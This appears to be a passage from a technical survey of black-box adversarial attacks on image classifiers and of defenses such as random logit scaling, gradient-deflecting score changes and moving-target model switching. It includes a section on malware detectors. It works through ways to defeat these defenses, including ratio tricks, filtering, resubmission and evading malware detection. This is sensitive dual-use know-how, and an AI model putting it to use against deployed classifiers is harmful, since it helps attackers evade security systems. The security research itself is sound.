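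Random search does worse than these figures suggest, because a single low draw of $m$ can produce a low score that good candidates rarely beat. If the scores depended only on the draws, the $n$-th answer would be a new low with probability $1/n$. The attacker would see about 7 new lows in the first 1,000 queries and about 2 more in the next 9,000.

Square Attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 behaved much like this. With $b$ = 1,000, its success rate was 44.5% after both 1,000 and 5,000 queries, and 46.2% after 10,000. Dashtbani and colleagues take the flat curve as a sign of genuine robustness, since extra queries do not help. But the curve would also be flat if the attack had stalled because of its standard acceptance rule, in which case a better rule could allow it to progress again.

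### How many attacks it stops

The comparison with other defenses also includes the one from *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Aithal and Li, 2022), which adds Gaussian noise to the logits only for pictures that the network classifies with low confidence. These pictures lie near a decision boundary, where an attacker eventually has to search.

The table gives attack success rates with up to 10,000 queries and a change of at most 0.05 to each pixel value. Input noise uses $\nu = 0.02$. ZO-signSGD is the same attack as ZOsignSGD, the relative of NES mentioned earlier.

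| Network and defense | NES | Bandit | Square | SignHunter | ZO-signSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-18, CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| No defense | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Input noise | 88.4% | 54.9% | 79.0% | 60.3% | 75.5% |
| Boundary Defense | 87.4% | 51.1% | 66.2% | 43.1% | 79.6% |
| Feature noise | 84.9% | 57.5% | 70.9% | 45.1% | 76.7% |
| RLS, 0.5 to 10 | 79.4% | 25.7% | 59.9% | 18.8% | 64.2% |
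| RLS, 0.5 to 1,000 | 73.0% | 1.6% | 43.1% | 17.9% | 65.4% |
| **ResNet-50, ImageNet** | | | | | |
| No defense | 99.3% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |
| Input noise | 83.8% | 53.3% | 75.5% | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| Boundary Defense | 78.4% | 82.3% | 87.8% | 76.5% | 71.5% |
| Feature noise | 79.6% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 58.0% | 68.3% |
| RLS, 0.5 to 10 | 57.8% | 54.2% | 59.6% | 24.5% | 51.8% |
| RLS, 0.5 to 1,000 | 56.9% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 21.4% | 48.5% |

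Against attackers who don't adapt, RLS with the wide range beats every noise defense in the table. It also beats AAA-sine, the wave-shaped curve of Chen and colleagues, but by only 2.8 points against Square Attack on the ResNet-18 (43.1% vs. 45.8%).

The remaining successes are harder to explain. NES still succeeded on 73.0% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, even though its gradient estimate should be close to a random direction. At the usual attack step of 0.001, the two pictures in an NES pair have nearly the same true margin, so the two answers differ almost entirely because of the two draws of $m$.

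A plausible explanation is that random changes often fool these networks when the attacker can shift every pixel value by 0.05 and try many times. RLS never alters the predicted class, so the attacker notices every change that works. Square Attack's results fit this explanation too. When Dashtbani and colleagues doubled the limit to 0.1, its success rate against the wide range rose from 43.1% to 85.5%, with an average of 38 queries per success. They did not measure how often random changes of the same size succeed without any feedback, so the table doesn't show how much of the remaining success rate a defense of this kind could prevent.

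For an attacker who reads logits, the effect of a range depends only on the ratio $b/a$, because multiplying $a$ and $b$ by the same number leaves every comparison of logit margins unchanged. In a test of Square Attack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, the success rate was 69.3% at a ratio of 20, 57.9% at 100, 60.4% at 200 and 53.0% at 2,000. The ratio of 20 corresponds to the range of 0.5 to 10, for which the main table gives 59.9% on 1,000 pictures. These two results for the same range differ by nearly ten points, so small differences between ranges are weak evidence that one defends better than another.

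### Averaging the rescaled answers

Averaging is the only adaptive attack that Dashtbani and colleagues tried on their own defense. They built it into Square Attack and ran it on the ResNet-18. The first test used 2,000 pictures with 1, 5 and 10 repeats, and gave the attacker 1,000 steps regardless of how many queries they took. A second test used 1,000 pictures with 25, 50 and 100 repeats.

| Defense | M = 1 | M = 5 | M = 10 | M = 25 | M = 50 | M = 100 |
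|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLS, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 72.2% | 74.1% |
| RLS, 0.5 to 100 | 36.0% | 42.8% | 44.9% | 63.9% | 72.9% | 71.9% |
| RLS, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 70.1% | 73.2% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 92.8% | 83.7% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 91.4% | 84.9% |
| Boundary Defense | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 88.9% | 84.4% |
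| Feature noise | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 86.6% | 83.9% |

With up to ten repeats, RLS resisted the attack clearly better than the noise defenses did, especially with the wider ranges. Its lead shrank with more repeats. At 100, the attack succeeded on 72% to 74% of pictures under RLS and on 84% to 85% under the other defenses.

The attacker also runs out of steps in the second test. Dashtbani and colleagues state a limit of 10,000 queries for all their experiments, which allows 400 steps at 25 repeats and 100 steps at 100 repeats. (They give 500 steps for 100 repeats, apparently an arithmetic slip.) Square Attack needs 115 queries on average against this network when it is undefended, so 100 steps are too few for many pictures. This probably explains why the success rate against input noise falls again after 25 repeats and why all the noise defenses end up at nearly the same figure.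 If the shortage of steps caps the success rate at about 85%, RLS is responsible for only the last 10 to 13 points.

The two halves of the table are not fully consistent. For the widest range, the success rate rises from 42.5% at ten repeats to 75.7% at 25, although the attacker has fewer steps. Some other setting probably differed between the tests. The left-hand column also gives a success rate of 56.8% for Square Attack with 1,000 queries, no averaging and input noise of 0.01, while another of the paper's tables gives 76.1%. Comparisons between defenses within a column are therefore more reliable than any single figure.

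Dashtbani and colleagues say that a wider range forces the attacker to average more answers. Whether it does depends on what the service returns. If it returns scores, most answers in a wide range carry almost no information, as the last row of the first table shows, and the attacker has to wait for a low draw of $m$. If it returns logits, the standard deviation of the returned margin is 52% of its average when the range goes up to 10 and 58% when it goes up to 1,000, so widening the range a hundredfold adds little noise relative to the average margin.

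### A ratio that cancels the factor

An attacker who sees at least three scores does not need to average. All differences between logits grow by the same factor $m$, so the ratio of two differences stays the same. The logarithms of the scores give the attacker these differences, as they did with AAA:

$$r = \frac{\log p'_1 - \log p'_2}{\log p'_1 - \log p'_3} = \frac{m z_1 - m z_2}{m z_1 - m z_3} = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}.$$

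For the logits 4, 3 and 1 this gives $1/3$ in every row of the first table, regardless of $m$. The ratio is positive while the prediction is correct and reaches zero when the runner-up's logit equals that of the correct class, so the attacker can minimize it instead of the margin. In the earlier example, one small square changed the logits of cat, dog and fox from 2.0, 1.5 and 0.0 to 1.9, 1.6 and 0.0. The ratio falls from 0.25 to 0.16 for every pair of draws, so the attacker correctly keeps the square.

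The ratio is an imperfect substitute for the margin because it also falls when the third class drops further behind. If the second and third classes are almost tied, the ratio stays close to 1 and guides the attacker poorly. With ten or a thousand classes, the attacker can do better by dividing by the gap between the top logit and the average logit, which should vary less from picture to picture. The error from a changing denominator disappears as the margin approaches zero.

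This attack follows in one step from the equation for $p'_i/p'_j$ in the RLS paper's appendix, but Dashtbani and colleagues did not test it, so its success rate is unknown. In their setting, the service returns the scaled logits themselves. The ratio is therefore exact on every query, and the attacker is effectively attacking an undefended network with a slightly different loss.

A classifier with only two classes has no third score to form such a ratio, but the attacker could repeat each query and keep the largest returned logit margin, which approaches $b$ times the true margin. For the range up to 10, the largest of 100 returned margins varies by about 1%, while their average varies by about 5%.

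### When the scores become labels

A service that returns scores can hide the ratio by making the smaller scores round to zero. Many programs store scores as 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent values much below $10^{-38}$. The score of a class that trails the top class by 10 logits stays above that limit only when $m$ is below about 8.7, which is true of 86% of draws between 0.5 and 10 but only 0.8% of draws between 0.5 and 1,000. With the wider range, the attacker would need about 120 repeats to get one usable answer. Rounding the scores to a few decimals would hide the ratio more often in both ranges.

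The wide range achieves this by removing nearly all the information from the scores, for customers as well as attackers. About 99% of its draws are above 10. At $m = 10$, a lead of one logit over a single rival becomes a score of 99.995%, and the doubtful cat picture, with a true score of 57%, comes back as 99.3% cat. Javeri and colleagues suspect a similar effect even in the range up to 10. They found that the gradient RLS exposes to an attacker sometimes pointed almost at right angles to the true one, and they suggest that the scaling had turned some answers into a score of 1 for one class and 0 for all the others.

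With the range up to 1,000, the service returns little more than labels. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that RLS does not protect against label-only attackers. An operator willing to give up this much information could return just the label, leaving attackers no scores to average and no ratio to compute.

### Choosing the scores from the gradient

Javeri and colleagues, one of whom also worked on RLS, start from the gradient that the attacker is trying to estimate. Let $p$ be the true scores, $q$ the returned ones, and $f$ and $\tilde f$ the margins computed from each. GCD looks for returned scores that solve

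$$\min_{q}\; \big\langle \nabla_x f(x),\, \nabla_x \tilde f(x) \big\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert p - q \rVert_1 \le \xi.$$

The inner product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they oppose each other. The distortion limit $\xi$ caps the sum of the absolute changes to the scores. It is 0.5 in the experiments, which lets the operator move up to a quarter of the total probability from some classes to others.

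The operator cannot solve this problem directly, because the gradient of $\tilde f$ depends on the scores the operator is trying to find. Javeri and colleagues therefore assume that the returned logits change with the pixels exactly as the true logits do. The defense then handles each query as follows.

1. Run the network and compute the gradient of the true margin with respect to the pixels.
2. Measure how quickly each class's logit changes along that gradient, and reverse the signs. With $J$ for the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every logit with respect to every pixel value, this gives the target direction $-J^{\top} J\, \nabla_z f$, with one number per class.
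3. Search for scores within the limit $\xi$ for which the slopes of the returned margin, with respect to the logits, match the target as well as possible.
4. Divide the scores by their sum. If a rival has overtaken the predicted class, swap the two scores.

The limit applies only in step 3, so the final scores can be further from the true scores than the limit allows. On ImageNet, the average distance was 0.58.

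Step 3 has less freedom than it may seem. Write $i$ for the top class, $j$ for the runner-up and $D = q_i - q_j$ for the returned margin. Its slopes with respect to the logits are

$$q_i(1 - D) \;\text{ for } i, \qquad -q_j(1 + D) \;\text{ for } j, \qquad -q_k D \;\text{ for any other class } k.$$

Whatever scores the operator chooses, the top class's slope is never negative and the rivals' slopes are never positive. The operator therefore can't make raising the top logit appear to lower the margin, but can shift weight from one rival to another.

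In the cat picture example, the true scores are 0.574 for cat, 0.348 for dog and 0.078 for fox. Moving 0.25 from dog to fox, a change chosen by hand rather than by the optimizer, uses up the limit exactly and gives 0.574, 0.098 and 0.328. The returned margin of 0.246 is close to the true 0.226, but an attacker who tries to lower it now pushes the picture toward fox, the class with the lowest true score. If the three logits respond to the pixels equally strongly and independently, the gradients of the two margins are 55° apart. Under the same assumption, no choice of scores could turn the gradient by more than 90°. The operator can exceed 90° only if some rival's logit tends to rise with the true margin, and step 2 uses the Jacobian to look for one.

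### What the two theorems establish

The theorems describe an operator who, for each query, returns the true scores with probability $\lambda$ and the altered scores otherwise. The actual defense always returns altered scores, so $\lambda = 0$.

Theorem 4.3 concerns gradient estimation. After $T$ steps, with averages taken along the attacker's path and both margins smoothed over the attack step,

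$$\lambda\; \overline{\lVert \nabla f \rVert^2} + (1 - \lambda)\; \overline{\langle \nabla f, \nabla \tilde f \rangle} \;\le\; \frac{C(\lambda)}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $C(\lambda)$ depends on the number of pixel values, the perturbation budget, how steep the two margins can be and how closely they agree. Javeri and colleagues rearrange this into an upper bound on the average squared gradient of the true margin. If the inner product is negative, the bound grows, and it grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero. They infer that the attacker then needs more steps.

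Fu and colleagues' objection to the theorems about input noise also applies here. A looser upper bound allows the attacker to do worse but does not guarantee it. At $\lambda = 0$, the first term disappears, and the theorem no longer bounds the true gradient on its own. The argument also requires a negative inner product, but Javeri and colleagues report only angles below 90° for their defense, which make the inner product positive. In that case the inequality favours the attacker. The product of the two gradients' lengths must shrink as $T$ grows, unless the angle approaches 90°.

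Theorem 4.4, about random search, is a lower bound on the attacker's mistakes and therefore the right kind of result. With $\theta$ for the angle between the two gradients in radians, and a Gaussian search direction,

$$P(\text{wrong sign}) \ge (1-\lambda)^2 \left[\frac{\theta}{\pi} - \frac{\mu d}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(\frac{L_1}{\lVert \nabla f \rVert} + \frac{\tilde L_1}{\lVert \nabla \tilde f \rVert}\right)\right].$$

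Here $L_1$ and $\tilde L_1$ limit how fast the two gradients can change. The first term reflects the case where both margins are linear. A random direction then raises one margin and lowers the other with probability $\theta/\pi$, so an angle of 50° makes 28% of comparisons wrong.

The second term makes the bound useless for ordinary steps on large pictures. An ImageNet picture has $d = 150{,}528$, and at $\mu = 0.001$ the factor in front of the inner bracket is 60. To keep the bound above zero at 50°, the two fractions must add up to less than 0.005. Neither gradient could then change by more than about half a percent per unit of distance, while the usual Euclidean budget is 5 units. Common networks are far less smooth, because their gradients jump at the kinks in their activation functions, and swapping two scores in step 4 can add more jumps.

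### What the measured angles explain

Javeri and colleagues ran Square Attack on ten ImageNet pictures for 200 steps and measured the angle between the true gradient and the gradient each defense exposed. Under GCD, the angles ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, many near 50°. Under AAA-sine, they were close to zero, which fits the chain-rule argument that a curve can keep the gradient's direction or reverse it but cannot rotate it to any other angle. On ten CIFAR-10 pictures, over 100 steps, the average angle was 25° to 28° under GCD and 8° to 10° under AAA-sine.

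Because this deflection is deterministic, averaging repeated answers does not remove it, but an attacker deflected by less than 90° still moves downhill. Where the margin is roughly linear, a step deflected by an angle $\theta$ makes $\cos\theta$ times as much progress as a perfect step. The attacker therefore needs about 1.13 times as many steps at 28°, 1.6 times as many at 50°, and ten times as many at 84.4°.

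On CIFAR-10, however, GCD cut the success rate of Square Attack from 99.4% to 30.7%, far more than a deflection of 25° to 28° should. Javeri and colleagues note that the angles do not establish the cause of the protection. One possible cause is that the optimizer returns quite different scores for neighbouring pictures, so that an unusually low margin traps the search, as a low draw of $m$ does in RLS. The successful attacks on CIFAR-10 took an average of only 11 queries, compared with 112 on the undefended network, so almost all of them succeeded before a trap could have much effect. If this is the cause, an attacker might recover by averaging the scores of slightly altered copies of each picture, which Javeri and colleagues did not try.

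### Success rates and the adaptive test

All the experiments allowed 1,000 queries per picture, a tenth of the usual budget. The table gives success rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with RLS in the range 0.5 to 10 and input noise at 0.01. "Euclidean" marks attacks that limit the total length of the change. The BruSLe attack alters only a few pixels but may change them completely.

| Defense | Bandit, Euclidean | Bandit | Square, Euclidean | Square | SignHunter | BruSLe |
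|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 98.0% | 87.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 79.8% |
| Input noise | 11.6% | 41.5% | 24.9% | 80.5% | 66.5% | 82.9% |
| Boundary Defense | 12.5% | 47.7% | 21.0% | 64.1% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| RLS | 4.2% | 25.1% | 12.8% | 47.3% | 21.1% | 51.8% |
| AAA-sine | 3.3% | 38.1% | 9.8% | 43.4% | 32.1% | 66.8% |
| GCD | 0.9% | 28.1% | 4.2% | 30.7% | 14.5% | 38.6% |

GCD has the lowest figure in every column but one. Its lead is smaller on ImageNet. On a ResNet-50, Bandit succeeded on 35.7% of pictures under GCD and 37.9% under AAA-sine. Square Attack had its lowest success rate under AAA-sine, at 47.1%. On the transformer ViT-B/16, AAA-sine did better than GCD against Square Attack (26.7% vs. 33.8%) and SignHunter (15.1% vs. 21.4%). These tests did not include NES, the most successful attack on RLS on CIFAR-10.

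The adaptive test on the ViT-B/16 that gave the earlier AAA-sine results also covered RLS and GCD. It used reversal after ten failures in a row.

| Defense | Averaging | Reversing | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| RLS | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
| GCD | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

The worst case for GCD in their data is the ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.8% of pictures on the same network, more than either adaptive version. They instead treat the last column as the worst case and conclude that GCD is the most robust of the three. But 33.8% is only 2.4 points below the figure for RLS, and a gap that small could be due to chance with 1,000 pictures.

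Both modifications weakened the attack on GCD, so neither counts as an attack adapted to it. Averaging is meant for random answers and reversing for margins that run backwards, and GCD returns neither. Javeri and colleagues do not state whether the ten repeats of each query counted toward the budget of 1,000, but the drop from 33.8% to 24.0% suggests they did. If so, the attacker who averaged against RLS had only 100 steps. That attacker also did not use the ratio, so the 36.2% for RLS is probably also too low for a worst case.

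### The need for gradients at every query

RLS takes a single multiplication and needs access only to the logits, whereas GCD needs the network's gradients for every picture, including those from ordinary customers. Fu and colleagues list access to the model's parameters among the main drawbacks of existing defenses of this kind. An operator who serves another company's model, or a version compiled only for prediction, may not have that access.

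The optimizer adds computation time. On ImageNet, Javeri and colleagues let it adjust only 20 of the 1,000 scores, the ten with the highest and the ten with the lowest values in the target direction, because searching over all of them took too long. They report that the defense increases total inference time by about 15%, but don't describe how they measured it. That figure is surprisingly low, because computing a gradient means running backwards through the whole network, which usually takes at least as long as the prediction itself, and the defense must then compute the target direction and run the search. It would be safer to time the complete defense on the intended hardware before relying on the 15%.

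## Switching among models between queries

An operator can also change which network answers, without altering the picture or the scores. This moving-target defense has two versions. In one, the operator keeps several trained networks and picks one at random for each query. In the other, the same network or group of networks answers every query until a scheduled replacement. Random choice can disturb any comparison the attacker makes between queries, whereas replacement disturbs only a comparison whose two queries fall on either side of a change.

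### What a change of network adds to a comparison

Suppose network $i$ answers for the current picture and network $j$ for the altered one. The attacker observes

$$f_j(x + \mu u) - f_i(x) = \big[f_j(x + \mu u) - f_j(x)\big] + \big[f_j(x) - f_i(x)\big].$$

The first bracket is the real effect of the change, and it shrinks as the attack step gets smaller. The second is the difference between the two networks' outputs for the same picture, which stays the same however small the step is.

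Take a picture to which network A gives a margin of 2.0 logits and network B a margin of 2.6, and a small change that lowers both margins by 0.01. If the operator picks between A and B with equal probability, four cases are equally likely:

| Answers for the current picture | Answers for the changed picture | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| A: 2.00 | A: 1.99 | −0.01 |
| B: 2.60 | B: 2.59 | −0.01 |
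| A: 2.00 | B: 2.59 | +0.59 |
| B: 2.60 | A: 1.99 | −0.61 |

In half the comparisons, the change the attacker measures is off by 0.6, sixty times the true change. With an attack step of 0.001, the finite-difference estimate of the slope is then +590 or −610 instead of −10.

Input noise also adds an error that does not shrink with the attack step, but the operator can enlarge that error only by degrading the picture. Over the four cases in the table, the error from switching has a standard deviation of 0.42. If a true change is typically 0.01, an attacker who estimates gradients needs about 1,800 times as many directions. Input noise would have to be thirty times the attack step to have the same effect, or $\nu = 0.03$ at a step of 0.001. In a small CIFAR-10 network, $\nu = 0.02$ already lowered accuracy by nearly four points. Switching between A and B causes no misclassification on this picture,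 because both networks classify it correctly.

Larger steps help the attacker here too. If the margins stay roughly linear, a step ten times as long raises the true change to 0.1 and cuts the factor from about 1,800 to 19.

### Telling the networks apart

The error from switching is large, but it takes only a few values, so the attacker can often recognize it. An observed change of 0.59 between two nearly identical pictures almost certainly means that two different networks answered. The attacker can discard that comparison and keep the ones near zero. With two equally likely networks, the attacker keeps half the comparisons, and with ten, a tenth. The attack then needs two or ten times as many queries instead of 1,800 times as many. This filter works only if the scores are precise and each network always gives the same answer to the same picture. The filter follows from the arithmetic above,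 and none of the experiments below tests it.

A random-search attacker does not need to filter the answers. Once network A has returned a record low of 2.0, every answer from B is too high to be accepted, so the attacker keeps a good candidate only when A answers. The search proceeds against A at half speed and ends when A misclassifies a candidate.

The attacker can also average the answers to repeated queries, though this is slower. If the operator draws network $i$ with a fixed probability $\alpha_i$, the mean answer converges to the average margin $\sum_i \alpha_i f_i(x)$, which is a fixed function of the picture. In the example, the attacker would need to average about 1,800 answers for each picture to bring the error in a comparison down to 0.01.

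The attacker's finished image works whenever the operator selects a model that it fools. An image that fools every model works regardless of the probabilities or schedule used to switch among them. If an image fools only one of ten equally likely models, it works on a tenth of submissions, and an attacker who can submit it 22 times has a 90% chance of causing at least one error. Random selection therefore protects much better when the attacker gets only one attempt, as when a camera photographs a passing road sign, than when the attacker can keep uploading the same file.

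Switching models on a schedule interferes even less with the attacker's search. After a switch, the attacker's recorded margin is out of date, but resending the current image gives a new one. This takes one query per switch, and the attacker must also resend a reference image occasionally to detect switches.

### MTDeep: solving a game for the probabilities

If some networks are weaker than others, drawing them with equal probability gives the attacker an easy target. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) computes the probabilities from a Stackelberg game between the operator and two types of user. Legitimate users send ordinary pictures, and adversaries send pictures made with one of several known attacks. In both cases, the operator's payoff is the answering network's accuracy on those pictures. A parameter sets the share of adversaries among the users. The operator first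 commits to a set of probabilities, and the adversary, who can learn them by watching the system, then picks the attack that works best against them. The game's solution gives the operator the best achievable result under those conditions.

The first test used three handwritten-digit classifiers: a convolutional network, a plain multilayer network and a recurrent network. Sengupta and colleagues computed adversarial images for each one with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step along the sign of the gradient, and showed them to all three. The table gives accuracy under attack. The last two rows follow from the first three.

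| Answering network | Attack built on convolutional | Attack built on multilayer | Attack built on recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 11.6% | 47.5% | 74.7% |
| Multilayer | 36.4% | 2.0% | 38.1% |
| Recurrent | 35.7% | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Equal probabilities | 27.9% | 24.5% | 40.8% |
| MTDeep's probabilities | 29.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% |

When all users are adversaries, the solution to the game is to use the convolutional network with probability 27.4%, the multilayer network with probability 6.1% and the recurrent network with probability 66.5%. All three attacks then do equally well, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one over another. Mixing the networks with equal probabilities gives most of the improvement, raising the worst case from 11.6% for the best single network to 24.5%. Solving the game adds less than five percentage points more.

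On ImageNet, the adversary used universal perturbations, each a single pattern that fools one network on most pictures. A mixture of six well-known networks reached 42% accuracy under attack, compared with about 20% for most of the networks alone. However, the mixture is less accurate on ordinary pictures, which the figures under attack do not show. When there are no adversaries, MTDeep always uses the most accurate network, ResNet-152, which has 95.5% accuracy. But the operator cannot tell which pictures are adversarial, so under the probabilities meant for heavy attack, accuracy on ordinary pictures is the weighted average of the networks' accuracies, which works out at 91.7%.

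In the third test, which used adversarially trained digit classifiers, Sengupta and colleagues report that MTDeep misclassifies about 24% of adversarial pictures and the best single network 20%, although the game's solution should never do worse than that network. Solving the game from their published payoffs gives about 16%, and choosing networks with equal probability gives 23%, so the 24% probably belongs to the equal-probability baseline. The decisive payoffs come from only 20 pictures.

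MTDeep runs only one network per query, so it adds no computation per answer, but the operator must train and store all the networks and keep them ready. None of the tests involved an attacker who queries the system. The guarantee also covers only the attacks in the payoff table, each of which targets one network.

### fMTD: new networks after deployment

Manufacturers of cars and cameras face a different problem, since they ship the same network in every unit. An attacker who extracts it from one unit can prepare adversarial examples for all of them. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, therefore let each device make its own networks after it has left the factory. Their system, fMTD, works in three steps:

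1. Add random numbers to the parameters of the factory network, independently for each copy.
2. Retrain each copy until its accuracy recovers. The copies are called fork models, and the default number is 20.
3. Send every picture to all the fork models and return the majority's class. If the models disagree too much, flag the picture as adversarial and, where possible, ask a person.

The device can repeat this when it is idle, for example while a car charges overnight, and replace the oldest fork model each time. So fMTD renews its networks on a schedule but does not pick one at random for each query.

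Song and colleagues attacked the factory network with the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for the smallest change to a picture that causes an error. All the resulting adversarial pictures fooled the factory network, but only 17.3% of them for CIFAR-10 and 7.2% for German road signs also fooled a newly trained network with the same architecture. With 20 fork models and suitable settings, the majority vote gave the right class for 98% of the adversarial pictures on both datasets. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at or slightly above that of the factory network. The alarm was less reliable, going off for more than 20% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures when any disagreement among the fork models counted as an attack.

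The choice of attack makes these results look better than they otherwise would. The smallest change that fools the factory network leaves the picture just across that network's decision boundary, so a network with a slightly different boundary can still classify it correctly. Song and colleagues found that the attack fools new networks more often as the change gets larger.

Retraining 20 fork models for road signs took about 45 minutes on a small embedded computer. Running all 20 on every picture would multiply the computation by 20, so the device can instead start with three chosen at random and add more only if they disagree. This used 3.1 to 8.4 fork models on average, depending on the threshold, and took 20% to 50% as long as running all 20.

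fMTD offers less protection against an attacker who queries the finished system. Having all the fork models vote hides the scores, but the system still gives the same answer to the same picture until the next renewal, so the attacker can compare answers reliably.

### Morphence: pools that expire

*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) describes a defense designed with repeated queries in mind. The operator makes a pool of ten networks from one base network by adding random noise to its weights and retraining each copy on differently rotated or shifted pictures. The operator then trains some of the copies on adversarial examples. For each query, the defense returns the output of the network with the highest confidence. After 1,000 queries, a new pool replaces the old one.

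Choosing a network by its confidence is a problem because a network without adversarial training can be very confident about an adversarial picture. On CIFAR-10, the original Morphence sent almost all the pictures from one attack to such networks. Morphence 2.0 therefore adds an out-of-distribution detector, which measures how far a picture's features are from those of the training pictures. Pictures beyond a threshold go to the most confident adversarially trained network, and the others go to the most confident network without adversarial training. The threshold is a percentile of the distances measured on ordinary pictures, so a lower percentile sends more ordinary pictures to the adversarially trained networks.

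The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when nine of the ten networks are adversarially trained. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated small gradient steps within the perturbation budget. SPSA estimates gradients from queries, much as NES does.

| Attack | No defense | Adversarial training | Morphence | Morphence 2.0, 95th percentile | Morphence 2.0, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
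| None | 83.6% | 75.4% | 82.7% | 83.3% | 79.4% |
| FGSM | 20.0% | 36.6% | 38.8% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| PGD | 10.1% | 14.5% | 10.3% | 28.2% | 52.0% |
| C&W | 1.3% | 1.3% | 40.9% | 45.1% | 44.7% |
| SPSA | 39.0% | 59.1% | 62.8% | 70.1% | 75.1% |

FGSM, PGD and C&W had full access to the base network but no access to the pool, so these rows measure how well adversarial examples transfer. Only SPSA queried the defense itself, and it was a weak attack here. The undefended network still classified 39.0% of pictures correctly, even though SPSA could change each pixel value by up to 0.3. By comparison, NES fooled undefended CIFAR-10 networks on almost every picture with a limit of 0.05. Changes as large as 0.3 are also easier to detect. A more careful attacker could keep the picture below the threshold, where a single network without adversarial training answers until the pool expires.

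Amich and colleagues tested renewal separately. They used SPSA to find pictures that fooled the first pool, then tried them on the next four pools. On handwritten digits, 87% of the pictures stopped working, but on CIFAR-10 only 21% did. All the pools come from the same base network, and even within a pool the networks share most of their weaknesses. When the researchers left out adversarial training, an SPSA picture that fooled one CIFAR-10 network fooled another 84% of the time, or 78% if the networks were trained on differently transformed pictures.

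A limit of 1,000 queries also lets many attacks finish, since Square Attack and NES need at most a few hundred queries on average against undefended CIFAR-10 networks. Ordinary customers' queries count toward the limit too, so a busy service would change pools in the middle of an attack, but the attacker can continue after resending one image.

Heavy traffic mainly hurts the operator, who has to train ten networks for every 1,000 queries. Amich and colleagues require that the stock of prepared pools last longer than it takes to make a new one. The stock covers a short burst, but over time the operator must produce pools as fast as customers use them up. At ten queries a second, a pool lasts 100 seconds, so if training one took an hour, the operator would need 36 training jobs running at all times. Morphence also runs all ten networks on each query to find the one with the highest confidence.

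### Four moving-target defenses against malware writers

In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) attacked MTDeep, Morphence, DeepMTD and StratDef under the same conditions. DeepMTD, like fMTD, retrains perturbed copies of a base network and checks how far they agree, while StratDef draws from a deliberately varied set of models. The task was to classify Android and Windows programs as malicious or harmless from lists of features, such as the system functions a program calls. The attacker saw only the predicted class.

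In the query attack, the attacker copies features from harmless programs into a malicious one until the system classifies it as harmless. The attacker makes only changes that should keep the program working. An attacker without inside knowledge picks the features at random. This method succeeded on an average of 72% and 90% of programs in the two Android datasets and 69% in the Windows dataset. These averages also include two voting schemes and an adversarially trained single network. It evaded most of the defenses in fewer than 150 queries.

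A second attack used substitute models. The attacker queried the system to collect labels, trained four different types of model on them, and then sent the system only the programs that fooled at least three of the four. This attack succeeded up to 96% of the time on the Android datasets and 42% on the Windows dataset, where the attacker could add features but not remove them. The usual substitute attacks, which do not check whether varied models agree, succeeded roughly 50% of the time on Android and 10% on Windows.

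Rashid and Such also submitted each successful program 100 times. Against MTDeep, Morphence and DeepMTD, it succeeded every time because these defenses hardly changed between queries. MTDeep's game had put all the probability on one model, and DeepMTD makes new models only when the system is idle. StratDef did change, and repeat submissions in the substitute attack succeeded between 53% and 95% of the time on average. StratDef was also the hardest to fool in several tests, and the random query attack succeeded only about 20% of the time against it on one Android dataset.

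Resubmitting the same input also identified the defense. If the answer varies over 100 submissions, the system is choosing at random. To find Morphence's renewal limit, Rashid and Such sent one program thousands of times and recorded when its label changed. From this they inferred a limit of at most about 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows the limit can complete an attack, or collect all the labels for a substitute model, while one pool is active. Rashid and Such describe this as a way to improve attacks but do not measure how many more programs would evade detection. They recommend that operators change models at times that do not depend on users' queries and mix different types of model, such as decision trees and neural networks.

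The malware results apply only partly to images, because adding a feature to a program is a large step and an attacker who sees only labels cannot compute the small differences in output that switching disturbs. However, the defense's failure to vary its outputs is not specific to malware, and an operator can check for it by sending the same input repeatedly.

### The case for mixing classifiers

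In theory, choosing between models at random can help even against an attacker who has full access to them and doesn't need queries. Suppose the attacker can fool network A with one change to a picture and network B with another, but no single change within the budget fools both. An operator who always uses the same network is wrong every time, while one who picks a network by coin toss is right half the time, whichever of the two changes the attacker makes.

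Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, generalize this argument. They model the problem as a game where the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker can move each picture by up to a fixed distance, with a small penalty for moving it. The attacker does best by moving only the pictures close to the decision boundary, since the others cannot cross it. The few pictures left in the strip they came from then belong mostly to the other class, so the defender does better by relabeling that strip. This moves the boundary, which changes the attacker's best reply. If neither side randomizes, the game has no equilibrium, so no fixed classifier is the best answer to every attack. Pinot and colleagues also prove that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers performs better under worst-case attack.

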